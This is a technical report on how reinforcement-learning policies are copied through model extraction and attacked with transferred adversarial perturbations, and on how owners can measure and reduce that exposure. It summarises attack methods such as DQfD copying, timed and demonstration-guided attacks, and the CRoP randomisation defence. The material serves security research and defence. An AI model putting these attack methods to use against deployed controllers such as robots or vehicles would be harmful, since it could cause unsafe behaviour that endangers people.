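# Defences against model extraction and black-box transfer attacks on reinforcement-learning policies

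## How reinforcement-learning policies are copied and attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Go and Atari video games, control robots and steer cars. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. The policy is nearly always a neural network.

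Training a good policy can take many millions of steps, and the owner usually keeps the network's weights secret. But someone who watches the policy at work, or feeds it inputs and records its outputs, can train a second network to act the same way. This is called model extraction. The deployed policy is the victim policy, and the second network is a surrogate. A surrogate can stand in for the product it copies. An attacker can also use it to develop inputs that mislead the victim, because inputs that mislead the surrogate often mislead the victim too. This is called a transfer attack.

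### States, rewards and values

Most of the basic ideas can be illustrated with CartPole, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Each step that the pole stays up earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole falls or time runs out. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) uses episodes of 500 steps.

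The return is the total reward over an episode, so a perfect policy scores 500. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and the return of a perfect episode falls from 500 to about 99.

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from starting in state s, taking action a, and following the policy from then on. In CartPole, the two pushes have similar Q-values in most states, because a competent policy can correct one wrong push. The values differ widely when the pole is about to tip too far to recover. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action and always takes the action with the highest. Other common algorithms, such as PPO and A2C, train a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

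Strictly, a policy receives an observation, such as a camera image or the last four frames of a game, rather than the state itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two, but much of the extraction literature uses "state" for both. The difference matters mostly when someone tampers with the observation without changing the state.

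### How a policy differs from a classifier

Research on stealing and fooling neural networks developed mainly around image classifiers. A classifier served over the internet often returns a confidence score for every class, whereas a deployed policy shows only the action it takes. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) counts this among the attacker's difficulties. It also limits the defender, because the usual protections for classifiers work by blurring or withholding scores, which the policy doesn't show in the first place. How much an action reveals also varies. An attacker who can repeatedly put a randomised policy in the same state can count how often it takes each action, and a robot controller that outputs joint torques reveals several real numbers at every step.

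A policy's inputs also come in sequence. Misreading one photograph has no effect on the next, whereas a wrong push moves the cart and so changes every later state. This can help an attacker, because one wrong action at the right moment can start a fall, but Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* that a single wrong action usually does an agent little harm. Individual inputs also have no correct labels, so the only measure of performance is the return.

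### Extraction as imitation learning

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes extraction from theft of the model file. An extractor has only the model's inputs and outputs, and trains a new model on them. Imitation learning, which grew out of teaching machines from human demonstrations, does much the same for policies: it uses recordings of an expert to train a policy that acts like the expert. Its methods work without the expert's consent. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) raise the concern that deployed robots could be copied this way, and Behzadan and Hsu had already turned an imitation method into an attack.

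Chen and colleagues formalise the link. They define an extraction as successful if, on any sequence of states, the copy's expected total reward is within δ of the victim's and the distance between the two policies' action distributions is at most ξ. An imitation algorithm that reduces this distance to ε achieves this if ε is at most ξ and the reward at stake in the steps where the policies differ totals less than δ. (The printed theorem reverses the inequality between ε and ξ; in the experiments the two are equal.) The result is weaker than it sounds because it compares both policies on the same sequence of states. Imitation methods differ when the copy runs on its own and generates its own states.

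Behaviour cloning trains a network on the recordings by supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels. It needs neither the environment nor the rewards. The clone can drift, however, because each error can take it into states that the recordings do not cover, where it errs more often. A clone that errs on one step in a hundred makes about five errors in a 500-step episode. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, although it did very well on one of their tasks, a simulated reaching arm.

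Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, or DQfD, begins with recordings and carries on by trial and error. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, first train a Q-network on the recordings alone. Part of the training loss is ordinary Q-learning, which ties the value of an action to the reward that followed plus the value of the next state. Another part pushes the demonstrated action above the rest:

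J_E(Q) = max_a [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and l is a margin that is zero for a_E and positive for any other action. Behzadan and Hsu set the margin to 0.8, so the loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's Q-value exceeds every other by at least 0.8. Without this loss, the network would give arbitrary values to actions the demonstrator never took and spread those errors to other states. The agent then trains in the environment, keeping the demonstrations permanently in its replay buffer. An attacker who uses DQfD therefore needs access to a working environment and its rewards, but the copy can outperform the demonstrator. Hester and colleagues trained agents that beat the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games.

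Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs the environment but no rewards. Ho and Ermon train two networks against each other. The discriminator estimates whether a state-action pair came from the copy or from the expert. The copy runs in the environment and is penalised for pairs that the discriminator can tell apart from the expert's. Training pushes the copy to visit the same states as the expert, equally often, and to act the same way there, so it also learns to come back when it drifts. GAIL needs few recordings of the expert. On most of the harder simulated bodies, the copy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the size of the dataset. However, GAIL used about as much interaction with the environment as the expert had needed to learn from rewards.

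### Copying the return and copying the behaviour

Return ratio is the copy's average return divided by the victim's, and it measures whether the copy performs the task as well. Fidelity measures how often the copy chooses the same action as the victim, including the victim's mistakes. A copy can have a high return ratio but low fidelity. For example, two CartPole policies can earn identical returns by keeping the pole up for 500 steps, while one lets the cart drift left and the other moves it back and forth in place. Their actions in the same states may agree little more often than the 50% expected from random choice.

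High return and high fidelity do not imply each other. A copy that agrees with the victim in 99 states out of 100 can still drop the pole if the other state is critical, and a DQfD agent that outperforms its demonstrator no longer matches it. Chen and colleagues found that a policy trained from scratch with the victim's own algorithm could choose very different actions from the victim, whereas their extracted copy stayed close to it. A competitor who wants a working product cares about return. An attacker who wants a stand-in for testing attacks cares more about fidelity, so a defence that reduces the copy's return may still leave that attacker with a usable stand-in. Fidelity also depends on the states in which it is measured, since a copy can match the victim only in the states the victim usually visits.

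### Perturbations that carry over

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network answer wrongly. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

η = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

The input is x, the network's weights are θ, the correct answer is y, and J is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each component of the input increases the loss. FGSM changes every component by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

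A policy has no correct answer to use as y. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) use the action the policy prefers, assuming that a trained policy is usually right. A DQN's choice of the highest Q-value gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they convert the Q-values into probabilities when calculating the gradient, without changing how the policy acts. In Pong, a perturbation too small to survive conversion to an 8-bit image made a DQN miss the ball.

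Such small changes work because they add up across many inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so an ε of 0.001 can shift the output by 28 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same calculation to apply. CartPole has only four inputs, so the changes add up to much less, and a small perturbation probably changes the action mainly in states where the policy was already close to switching.

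The same reasoning accounts for transfer. A perturbation only has to be large enough and point in roughly the same direction as the victim's gradient, and networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar functions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. When a deep network and a shallow, nearly linear one both misclassified an adversarial image, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for a type of network that behaves much less linearly. They accept that this explains only part of the effect. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists rival explanations based on shared features, weights or decision boundaries. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared architecture mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another.

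Attacks can transfer much better from one policy to another than in the reverse direction. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) reports that 98% of the states that misled a PPO policy for a simulated hopping robot also misled an A2C policy, but only 13% of those that misled the A2C policy also misled the PPO policy. An attacker who trains their own policy therefore can't be sure that attacks developed on it will work on the victim. Extraction makes success more likely because the surrogate learns from the victim's own choices where the victim switches from one action to another, and a perturbation has to push the state across that boundary.

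None of this evidence can show that the surrogate contributed to a transfer attack unless the test included a random-noise baseline. On the linear account, random noise should do little, since on average it points neither with the gradient nor against it. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations often hurt agents only marginally more than random noise did.

### Four attackers

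The surrogate an attacker can build depends on their access to the victim policy. Most of the literature falls into four cases, and the rest of this report uses the short names given in the table.

| Attacker | Sees the victim's actions | Chooses the victim's inputs | Has the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | Yes, in ordinary operation | No | No |
| Operator | Yes | Only by running it in different situations | Yes |
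| Querier | Yes | Yes, any state at all | No |
| Outsider | No, or only in old recordings | No | Sometimes |

An attacker who can only watch the agent has to copy it from recordings, using behaviour cloning or related methods. Zhao and colleagues study this case using a network that predicts the agent's next moves from a sequence of past observations and actions. Their example is air combat, where a pilot who has seen an opposing aircraft manoeuvre wants to know what it will do next.

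In Chen and colleagues' work, the attacker is an operator, someone who buys the robot or starts the game-playing program, runs it in its normal environment and records what it does. An attacker with access to the environment can use GAIL, and also DQfD if the rewards are visible. Behzadan and Hsu's attacker records the victim without steering it, but is still an operator for most purposes because it has a replica of the victim's environment and can see the victim's rewards.

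The querier can submit any state and receive an action, as with a policy served through an API, but has no simulator. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the equivalent for classifiers as data-free extraction, in which the attacker invents queries and refines them based on the answers. Choosing queries is the hard part with a policy, because most inputs in the format of a state never occur in operation, and a copy that is accurate only on those is of little use. Without a simulator, the querier also cannot run the copy to see where it drifts.

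The outsider never queries the victim in its current form. They may have a public model for the same task, a policy they trained themselves, or recordings from before the owner installed a defence. Huang and colleagues tested a well-equipped outsider, who had the training environment and computed perturbations on an independently trained policy. These perturbations worked less well than ones computed on the victim itself, and even less well when the training algorithm differed, but in most games they still cut the return significantly. Outsiders matter more than their strength suggests, because changing or monitoring the victim's responses doesn't stop an attacker who never queries it.

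Real attackers can combine these positions. An attacker with both free queries and a simulator could run the copy, collect the states where it strays and query the victim for its action in each, which removes the main weakness of behaviour cloning. An attacker who has a surrogate still needs separate access to alter observations while the victim is running, and can alter only the current one, because earlier observations are already in the agent's memory.

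## Measuring how easily a policy can be copied and attacked

An owner can find out how exposed a policy is by building surrogates from the information a realistic attacker would have, checking how closely they match the policy, and testing whether perturbations computed on them mislead it. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes extraction attacks on reinforcement-learning policies as limited, so these methods come from a handful of experiments. Several of those experiments lack a comparison that an owner could easily include.

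### A test in four steps

1. Choose the attacker. Decide which of the watcher, operator, querier and outsider could reach this policy, and what each would see. Always include the outsider.
2. Train surrogates at several budgets, from a few episodes up to more than any attacker could plausibly collect. Train more than one at each budget, since results vary from run to run and an attacker can keep the best.
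3. Measure each surrogate's return ratio and fidelity. Then compute perturbations on it and apply them to the victim.
4. Install the defence and repeat everything with an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and retrains the surrogate on the defended policy's behaviour.

The attacker's budget can have three parts: recorded steps of the victim, the attacker's own steps in the environment, and queries to the victim while developing the attack. Adding them together, or reporting only the smallest, makes an attack seem to need more or fewer resources than it does.

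The return ratio can be misleading where returns can be negative. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a copy that averages 0 has a return ratio of zero, although it plays far better than a random policy. Subtracting a random policy's return from the copy's return and the original policy's return before taking the ratio solves the problem.

Fidelity is hard to interpret without a reference point, because a randomised policy can choose different actions in the same state. Chen and colleagues compared the victim's actions with a second sample from the same victim, the extracted copy's actions, and the actions of a policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm. The second sample shows the best agreement a copy could reach, and the policy trained from scratch shows how much agreement comes from the task alone.

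A transfer test is more informative when it records both how often the victim's action changes and how much return the victim loses, because many changed actions do no harm. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size shows whether the surrogate's gradient contributed anything, and comparing it with perturbations from an independently trained policy shows whether copying the victim did. A white-box attack on the victim helps to show whether a failed transfer reflects a robust victim or only a poor surrogate.

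### Two attacks on CartPole

Behzadan and Hsu measured transfer with three amounts of recorded data. The victims were DQN, A2C and PPO policies trained on CartPole. They recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps of each, equivalent to ten, five or two full episodes, and used DQfD to train a copy from each recording. They show the copies' first 100,000 training steps, which were too few for convergence on an optimal policy.

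They then tried two attacks. In the transfer attack, they used the copy to compute an FGSM perturbation of size 0.01 at each step. If it changed the copy's action, they gave the victim the same perturbed input and counted a success if the victim's action changed too. In the timed attack, they trained another network to choose when to interfere. Each interference made the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value according to the copy, and reduced the attacker's reward by 1. At the end of the episode, the attacker received a reward equal to the return the victim had failed to collect, out of a possible 500. The table reports this lost return as regret.

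| Victim | Recorded steps | Successful transfers per 500 steps | Regret under the timed attack | Interferences per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 175.1 | 490.7 | 7.1 |
| DQN | 2,500 | 78.2 | 488.1 | 8.1 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 3.3 | 486.4 | 10.6 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 156.4 | 490.9 | 8.5 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 151.5 | 487.6 | 8.7 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 21.6 | 487.2 | 6.2 |
| PPO | 5,000 | 173.9 | 490.2 | 8.7 |
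| PPO | 2,500 | 113.0 | 487.2 | 7.8 |
| PPO | 1,000 | 74.7 | 477.6 | 7.3 |

For the DQN victim, shortening the recording from 5,000 steps to 1,000 reduced successful transfers from 35% of steps to less than 1%. But the timed attack with the same 1,000-step copy still caused a regret of 486, which means that the pole fell after about 14 steps. Two episodes of footage can therefore be enough for a damaging attack, even when the transfer rate is low.

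The results differ because the transfer attack depends on where the copy switches between actions, whereas the timed attack only needs the copy to identify the worse push. A copy can learn this easily in CartPole, especially a DQfD copy, which also learns from the environment's rewards. It can rank the two pushes correctly when the pole is tipping and still switch between them in the wrong place.

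The timed attack also leaves out the hardest part of a real attack, because Behzadan and Hsu assume that every perturbation forces the chosen action. This is a large assumption given their own transfer counts, in which the 1,000-step copy changed the DQN's action about three times in 500 steps, whereas the timed attack forced ten or eleven actions within 14 steps. Larger perturbations or direct control of the sensor feed might force actions that often, but they tested neither. The figure of 1,000 observations also understates the access required, because their procedure trains the attacking network against the victim itself.

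A simple baseline, pushing the cart the same way at every step, is also missing. This makes the pole fall after about ten steps, so an attacker who could force any action could cause a regret of about 490 without copying the policy.

Even a poor copy with a low transfer count can help an attacker who has another way to force actions, because the attacker can use it to decide when to interfere and which action to force. That guidance would help more in a task with many actions and few critical moments than it does in CartPole.

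The transfer counts also have weaknesses. Behzadan and Hsu don't report how many perturbations they tried, so a low count could mean that few perturbations fooled the copy. They also don't report how much return the victims lost or how random noise affected them. If the A2C and PPO victims sampled their actions, some of those actions would have changed without any perturbation, which might partly explain why the PPO count fell less than the DQN count.

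### Inferring the training algorithm from the actions

Behzadan and Hsu always used DQfD, whatever algorithm had trained the victim. Chen and colleagues argue that this choice matters, and their attack begins by working out the victim's algorithm. For each task, they trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR (the last two are relatives of A2C). They recorded 50 action sequences from each policy, or 12,500 per task, and trained a recurrent network to predict the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions (lefts and rights in CartPole), without the states.

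The network identified the right algorithm for 82.4% of CartPole sequences on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 99% for PPO and 95% for DQN down to 54% for ACER. A random forest, which does not use the order of the actions, scored 44.6%. Accuracy was higher in Pong, which has six actions. Chen and colleagues divided sequences rather than policies between the training and test sets, so the network had probably been trained on other sequences from the same policies. That would inflate the 82.4%, but probably not by much, because the network did nearly as well on policies newly trained with different settings.

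In the second stage, they ran GAIL with a learner that used the algorithm they had identified. They repeated the process 30 times on CartPole, with PPO and DQN victims. Copies often earned as much as the victim when the learner's algorithm matched the victim's, but rarely when it didn't. In one example, a PPO learner copying a PPO victim reached a return ratio of 100% on its second attempt, whereas one copying an ACER victim never reached the victim's return.

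Fidelity was also high when the copy used the same algorithm as the victim. Chen and colleagues gave both policies the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and compared the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. The copies did not inherit a watermark that the owner had trained into the victim to help prove theft later.

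These results apply to an operator with a simulator and time for several attempts. Chen and colleagues estimate that the copying stage takes about as many resources as training a new policy from scratch. For a task like CartPole, a thief who only wanted a working product would save little by copying.

### What copying adds to a transfer attack

The earliest transfer tests on policies used separately trained policies rather than copies of the victim. In 2017, Huang and colleagues trained policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms, DQN, A3C and TRPO. They kept up to three good policies for each combination of game and algorithm, and used each to attack the others. Attacks became weaker when transferred, especially between algorithms. But when the attacker could change a few pixels by a large amount instead of every pixel by a tiny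 one, attacks computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did almost as much damage as those computed on the victim's own network, in most combinations of game and algorithm.

Huang and colleagues had thus set a baseline that any attack using an extracted copy should beat: an attack using a policy that the attacker trains independently with the victim's algorithm. Chen and colleagues didn't use this baseline. In their transfer test on Pong, they computed 1,000 FGSM perturbations on each surrogate. The perturbations succeeded more often when the surrogate was an extracted copy from the victim's algorithm family than when it was a policy trained by another algorithm. The improvement could come from knowing the algorithm, from copying the victim, or from both. Their perturbation size was 0.15, which is 150 times the smallest size at which Huang and colleagues often halved the score,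 if both used pixel values from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with random noise.

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer attacks on TORCS, a driving simulator. Perturbations from a copy of the victim did more damage than those from a separately trained policy, whether or not the surrogate shared the victim's network structure. However, the copy learned from the victim's Q-values for every action, which deployed policies don't normally reveal.

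Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker much less access. Their attacker observes only some of the signals passing between the agent and its environment. They found that small random noise significantly reduced the scores of ordinary Atari agents. To separate the effect of noise from the effect of transfer, they trained their DQN and PPO victims with random noise and attacked only those. They then used behaviour cloning to copy the victim from recorded frames and actions. In all four games, perturbations generated from the copy did about as much damage as those from a surrogate trained in the victim's environment with the victim's algorithm.

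Copying beat independent training in one experiment and only equalled it in the other. The extra information in the Q-values may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Given the result from Inkawhich and colleagues, preventing copying may do little against transfer attacks if the environment is public and the algorithm is standard. If the environment is private, copying gives an observer an attack that would otherwise require a simulator. This takes a lot of footage, since the copy learned from roughly five million recorded steps, assuming each training iteration used one batch.

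An attack can work even without access to the victim's actions. Inkawhich and colleagues also trained a network on frames alone to predict the next frame. Perturbations computed on this network were generally weaker than those from the copied policy, but in Breakout they were about as effective. The victim's choices there are visible in how its paddle moves, even when the action signal is hidden.

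### Keeping the training algorithm secret

Copies made with the wrong algorithm did badly, so Chen and colleagues propose that owners design a new training algorithm, very different from the familiar ones, and keep it secret. They didn't test this defence, though they acknowledge that their network cannot correctly identify an algorithm outside the five it was trained on.

Their other results suggest that small departures from a standard algorithm would hide very little. They trained new CartPole victims with altered settings, without retraining the network that identifies the algorithm:

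| Change to the victim | Average accuracy | PPO victims | DQN victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 99% | 95% |
| Learning rate 50% higher | 79.0% | 98% | 80% |
| Learning rate 20% lower | 78.4% | 91% | 72% |
| Twice as many training steps | 80.0% | 83% | 88% |
| One extra hidden layer | 71.6% | 65% | 96% |

The extra layer disguised PPO victims most effectively, but the network still identified about two-thirds of their sequences. An attacker who suspects a disguise could also add altered policies to the training set.

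A completely new algorithm would be harder to recognise, but the attacker may not need to. An operator can run GAIL with each of five candidate algorithms and keep the copy with the highest return. Chen and colleagues' procedure already repeats the copying until the return is good enough. Behaviour cloning involves no reinforcement-learning algorithm, so there is none to choose. Inkawhich and colleagues cloned DQN and PPO victims in the same way, using a network structure different from the victims', and both sets of attacks worked.

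The evidence that keeping the training algorithm secret helps comes from only one imitation method on one simple task. GAIL with a mismatched learner may fail because the algorithm matters, or because that particular combination trains badly. If a former employee reveals the algorithm, the owner also has to retrain the policy with a different one to restore secrecy. An owner who already has an unpublished algorithm loses nothing by keeping it secret, but shouldn't rely on that for protection, and giving up a well-tested algorithm for the sake of secrecy seems unwise.

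### Attacks from recordings alone

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, gave the attacker even less access. They attacked safe reinforcement-learning policies, which are trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. In their simulated tasks, the cost counts the steps on which a vehicle or drone speeds or leaves its permitted area. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task, but never queries the victim policy.

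The attacker first trains a policy in the simulator, along with a network that scores states. The network learns to give −1 to states in the recordings and +1 to states that the attacker's own policy visits, so a high score marks a state that a safe policy tends to avoid. The attacker's policy then trains to earn reward while avoiding high scores, and after two rounds of this it becomes the surrogate. Another network learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and the action taken. During the attack, these three networks form a chain:

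maximise ĉ( f( o, π̂(o + δ) ) ) over every δ whose components are at most ε in size

Here o is the true observation and δ the perturbation. The surrogate π̂ chooses an action from the perturbed observation, f predicts the resulting state, and ĉ scores that state. The attacker improves δ in 25 small gradient steps and passes o + δ to the victim. The attacker's aim is to cause actions that lead to unsafe states, rather than just any change of action as in FGSM.

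At the largest perturbation size, the average safety cost per episode rose from 0.1 to 257 in a task where a car drives down a corridor, and from 0 to 256 in the drone version. Episodes last 300 steps, so the attacked policies violated the safety constraints most of the time. The attack beat random noise of the same size in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size. In the other three, all at small or medium sizes, it did no better than noise.

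Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of five runs with random noise. They altered the compressed version of the camera image inside the robot's software, so the result shows what an intruder in the perception system could do. It does not show that someone could achieve the same effect by changing the scene in front of the camera.

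The recordings didn't have to come from the victim. When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different policy trained for the same task, the median attack caused 1.03 times the safety cost of one based on the victim's own recordings. The attacker appears to need mostly knowledge of the task, which recordings of any competent policy provide. Even if an owner keeps all recordings of the deployed policy private, an attacker could still use a research dataset from another laboratory. The surrogate's fidelity to the victim is also a poor guide to risk here, because the surrogate may have been trained without any recordings of the victim.

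Return alone can hide the harm this attack does. In the drone corridor task, the victim's average return rose from 829 to 964 as the perturbations grew, while the safety cost rose from 9 to 256. Total safety cost can also understate the harm, because a drone that crashes early has fewer steps in which to break a rule. In a task where the drone flies in a circle, violations per step kept rising with the perturbation size, but the total safety cost eventually fell because 94% of episodes were ending early. For a policy with safety limits, step 3 therefore needs to measure the violation rate and the share of episodes cut short as well as the return.

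### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Every figure in such a test describes a policy and an attack together. If the attack is weak, an undefended policy can look robust, and a defence can get the credit for the attacker's failure. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, provide an extreme case. They applied several attacks to one undefended policy that controls a simulated arm from images, always with the same limit on the size of the perturbation:

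| Attack | Access to the victim | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 870.9 |
| Square, a random search over patches of the image | 202 queries per step | 870.7 |
| PGD, a repeated form of FGSM | White-box | 232.3 |
| SimBA, a search by small trial changes | 400 queries per step | 2.7 |
| SEBA | 800,000 queries beforehand, for a whole set of tasks or each one | 0.3 |

Square caused almost no loss of return even with no defence, so an owner who tested a defence with Square alone could not have told whether it helped. The white-box attack, PGD, wasn't the strongest either. PGD uses the victim's gradient to change its current action, without accounting for later effects. SEBA learns to predict the victim's future reward under perturbation, and trains a generator of perturbations to reduce it. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026)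 also criticise gradient attacks in general for treating each time step separately and so missing the long-term objective. A white-box attack gives a useful upper bound on the damage only if it targets the harm that the owner cares about.

SEBA also works without copying the policy, so a defence that made every surrogate useless might not stop it. Making it harder to send the 800,000 queries SEBA uses would be a more effective defence against it.

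Random noise is also a weak test that can make a policy look more robust than it is. Fan and colleagues tested three victim policies that had been trained under adversarial or random perturbation to drive a car in a circle. Under random noise, their average safety cost was between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for an ordinary victim. Under the attack built from recordings, it was between 65 and 72, compared with 97 for the ordinary victim. In the drone corridor task, the same kinds of training raised the cost to between 108 and 259, compared with 66 for the ordinary victim.

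A defence that stops a transferred attack may succeed partly because the surrogate is poor. The best-protected victim in the circle task had trained with a penalty for changing its action when the observation changed slightly. Its cost was only 0.8 under the transferred attack, but rose to 7.5 when Fan and colleagues computed the perturbations with the victim's own gradients. The defence worked well in both cases, but an owner who saw only the first figure would underestimate the cost of the second attack about ninefold. Results can also depend on the perturbation size. One group of cars that had learned to drive more slowly had a safety cost of zero at sizes up to 0.10, but between 29 and 68 at 0.20.

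Some attacks are weak only because nobody tuned them to the victim policy. Many recent attacks train a network to produce perturbations, and that training has its own settings, such as the learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produce the strongest attackers against one defence often fail against another. A researcher who tunes an attack on an undefended policy and reuses the settings on the defended one will therefore tend to overstate how well the defence works. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each agent, compared with the 30 to 200 they found in earlier work. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes training new attackers for each victim, and reports the victim's lowest return across three types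 of attack. Few policy owners could train thousands of attackers, but they can retune the attack on the defended policy and report the worst result instead of the average.

Like the attack, the surrogate needs to be adapted to the defence by retraining it on the defended policy, with a larger budget if the defence makes each observation less informative. If the defence randomises some actions, the attacker can submit the same state several times and copy the most common action. If the defence gives false answers outside the policy's working range, the attacker can try to keep queries inside that range, as the Stealthy Imitation attack does. If transfer fails after one gradient step, more steps may not help. Inkawhich and colleagues found that an attack with repeated steps transferred no better than a single-step one, probably because the perturbation became too specific to the surrogate.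 Perturbations that work on several different surrogates at once would be a better next attempt.

Published figures are a poor substitute for running these tests. *RoAd-RL* (2026) describes evaluation in this field as fragmented, with custom code, inconsistent procedures and no widely adopted benchmark. Two defences with similar reported results may have faced attackers of very different strength, so an owner choosing between them has to test both against the same attacks, retuned for each defence.

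## Randomising actions within a limit on lost reward

An owner who can't hide a policy's actions can make them less consistent. If an agent sometimes plays its second or third choice, recordings show its preferences less clearly, so a copier should need more of them. Chen and colleagues suggested this as a way to disguise the training algorithm and make exact imitation harder, but left it for future work. Random actions can ruin an agent's performance, so Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP) allows only those that should reduce reward only slightly.

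Behzadan and Hsu sketched CRoP in 2019, at the end of the paper that introduced their copying attack. In each state, the agent lists its best action and every other action whose Q-value falls short of the best by less than a maximum tolerable loss. It then picks one of these uniformly at random. Their pseudocode reverses the inequality and lists the actions that fall short by at least that amount, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear. They didn't test the idea, and noted that choosing the limit well would require a model of how the number of observations affects a copy's accuracy.

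### The rule and what it costs

Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, gave the rule two settings, δ and ρ. In each state, the agent plays its best action with probability δ. Otherwise it chooses at random among the other actions whose Q-values are less than ρ below the best action's. If there are none, it plays the best action.

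Suppose four actions have Q-values of 10.0, 9.9, 9.7 and 8.0, and ρ is 0.5. The second and third actions qualify, but the fourth does not. With δ = 0.7, the agent plays the best action 70% of the time and each of the next two 15% of the time. The expected loss is 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.06 per step. The table compares this with other versions of the rule in the same state.

| Version | Plays 10.0 | Plays 9.9 | Plays 9.7 | Plays 8.0 | Expected loss per step | Bound per step |
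|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.7 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| δ = 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 2019 sketch as intended | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 2019 sketch as printed | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | None |

The expected loss is at most (1 − δ)ρ per step, because the agent departs from its best action at most a fraction 1 − δ of the time and loses less than ρ each time. Over an episode of N steps, the bound is N(1 − δ)ρ. For 500 steps like this one, with δ = 0.7, the bound is 75 and the expected loss is 30.

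The bound holds only if the Q-values are accurate, and Piazza and Behzadan stress that ρ limits the expected loss rather than the actual loss. If the network overrates an action by 1 point, the rule can allow that action even though it loses almost 1.5 points. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In a game that gives one point every fifty steps, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0 allow a loss of five points for every point available. The rule also needs a Q-value for every action. A DQN computes these, but the owner of a PPO or A2C policy would have to train another network to estimate them.

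This version of the rule, Q-diff, is one of three. The other two compare an action with V(sₜ₋₁), the value of the best action in the previous state. A-diff permits any action for which Q(sₜ, a) − V(sₜ₋₁) is greater than −ρ, and A⁺-diff permits an action only if the difference is zero or more. After a mistake, the agent is in a worse state, so few actions qualify and it acts cautiously. After a lucky turn, many actions qualify, including some far worse than the best one now available, so the loss can exceed N(1 − δ)ρ. A⁺-diff is poorly suited to CartPole because every step there gives the same reward. With exact values the difference can never be above zero, so which actions qualify depends on small errors in the Q-values.

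### What repeated observation gives away

An attacker who sees the agent in the same state several times can often identify the best action by counting which one the agent takes most. In the worked example with δ = 0.7, this works about 97% of the time after eleven visits. An attacker who can query the agent can submit the state eleven times. One who can only watch rarely sees exactly the same state twice, but training a neural network on the recordings has a similar effect because the network pools similar states.

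With δ = 0.2, the best action appears in 20% of visits and the other two in 40% each, so a copier who chooses the most frequent action gets the second- or third-best one. An adaptive attacker can still identify the best action because its frequency differs from the other two, but this takes around sixty visits instead of eleven.

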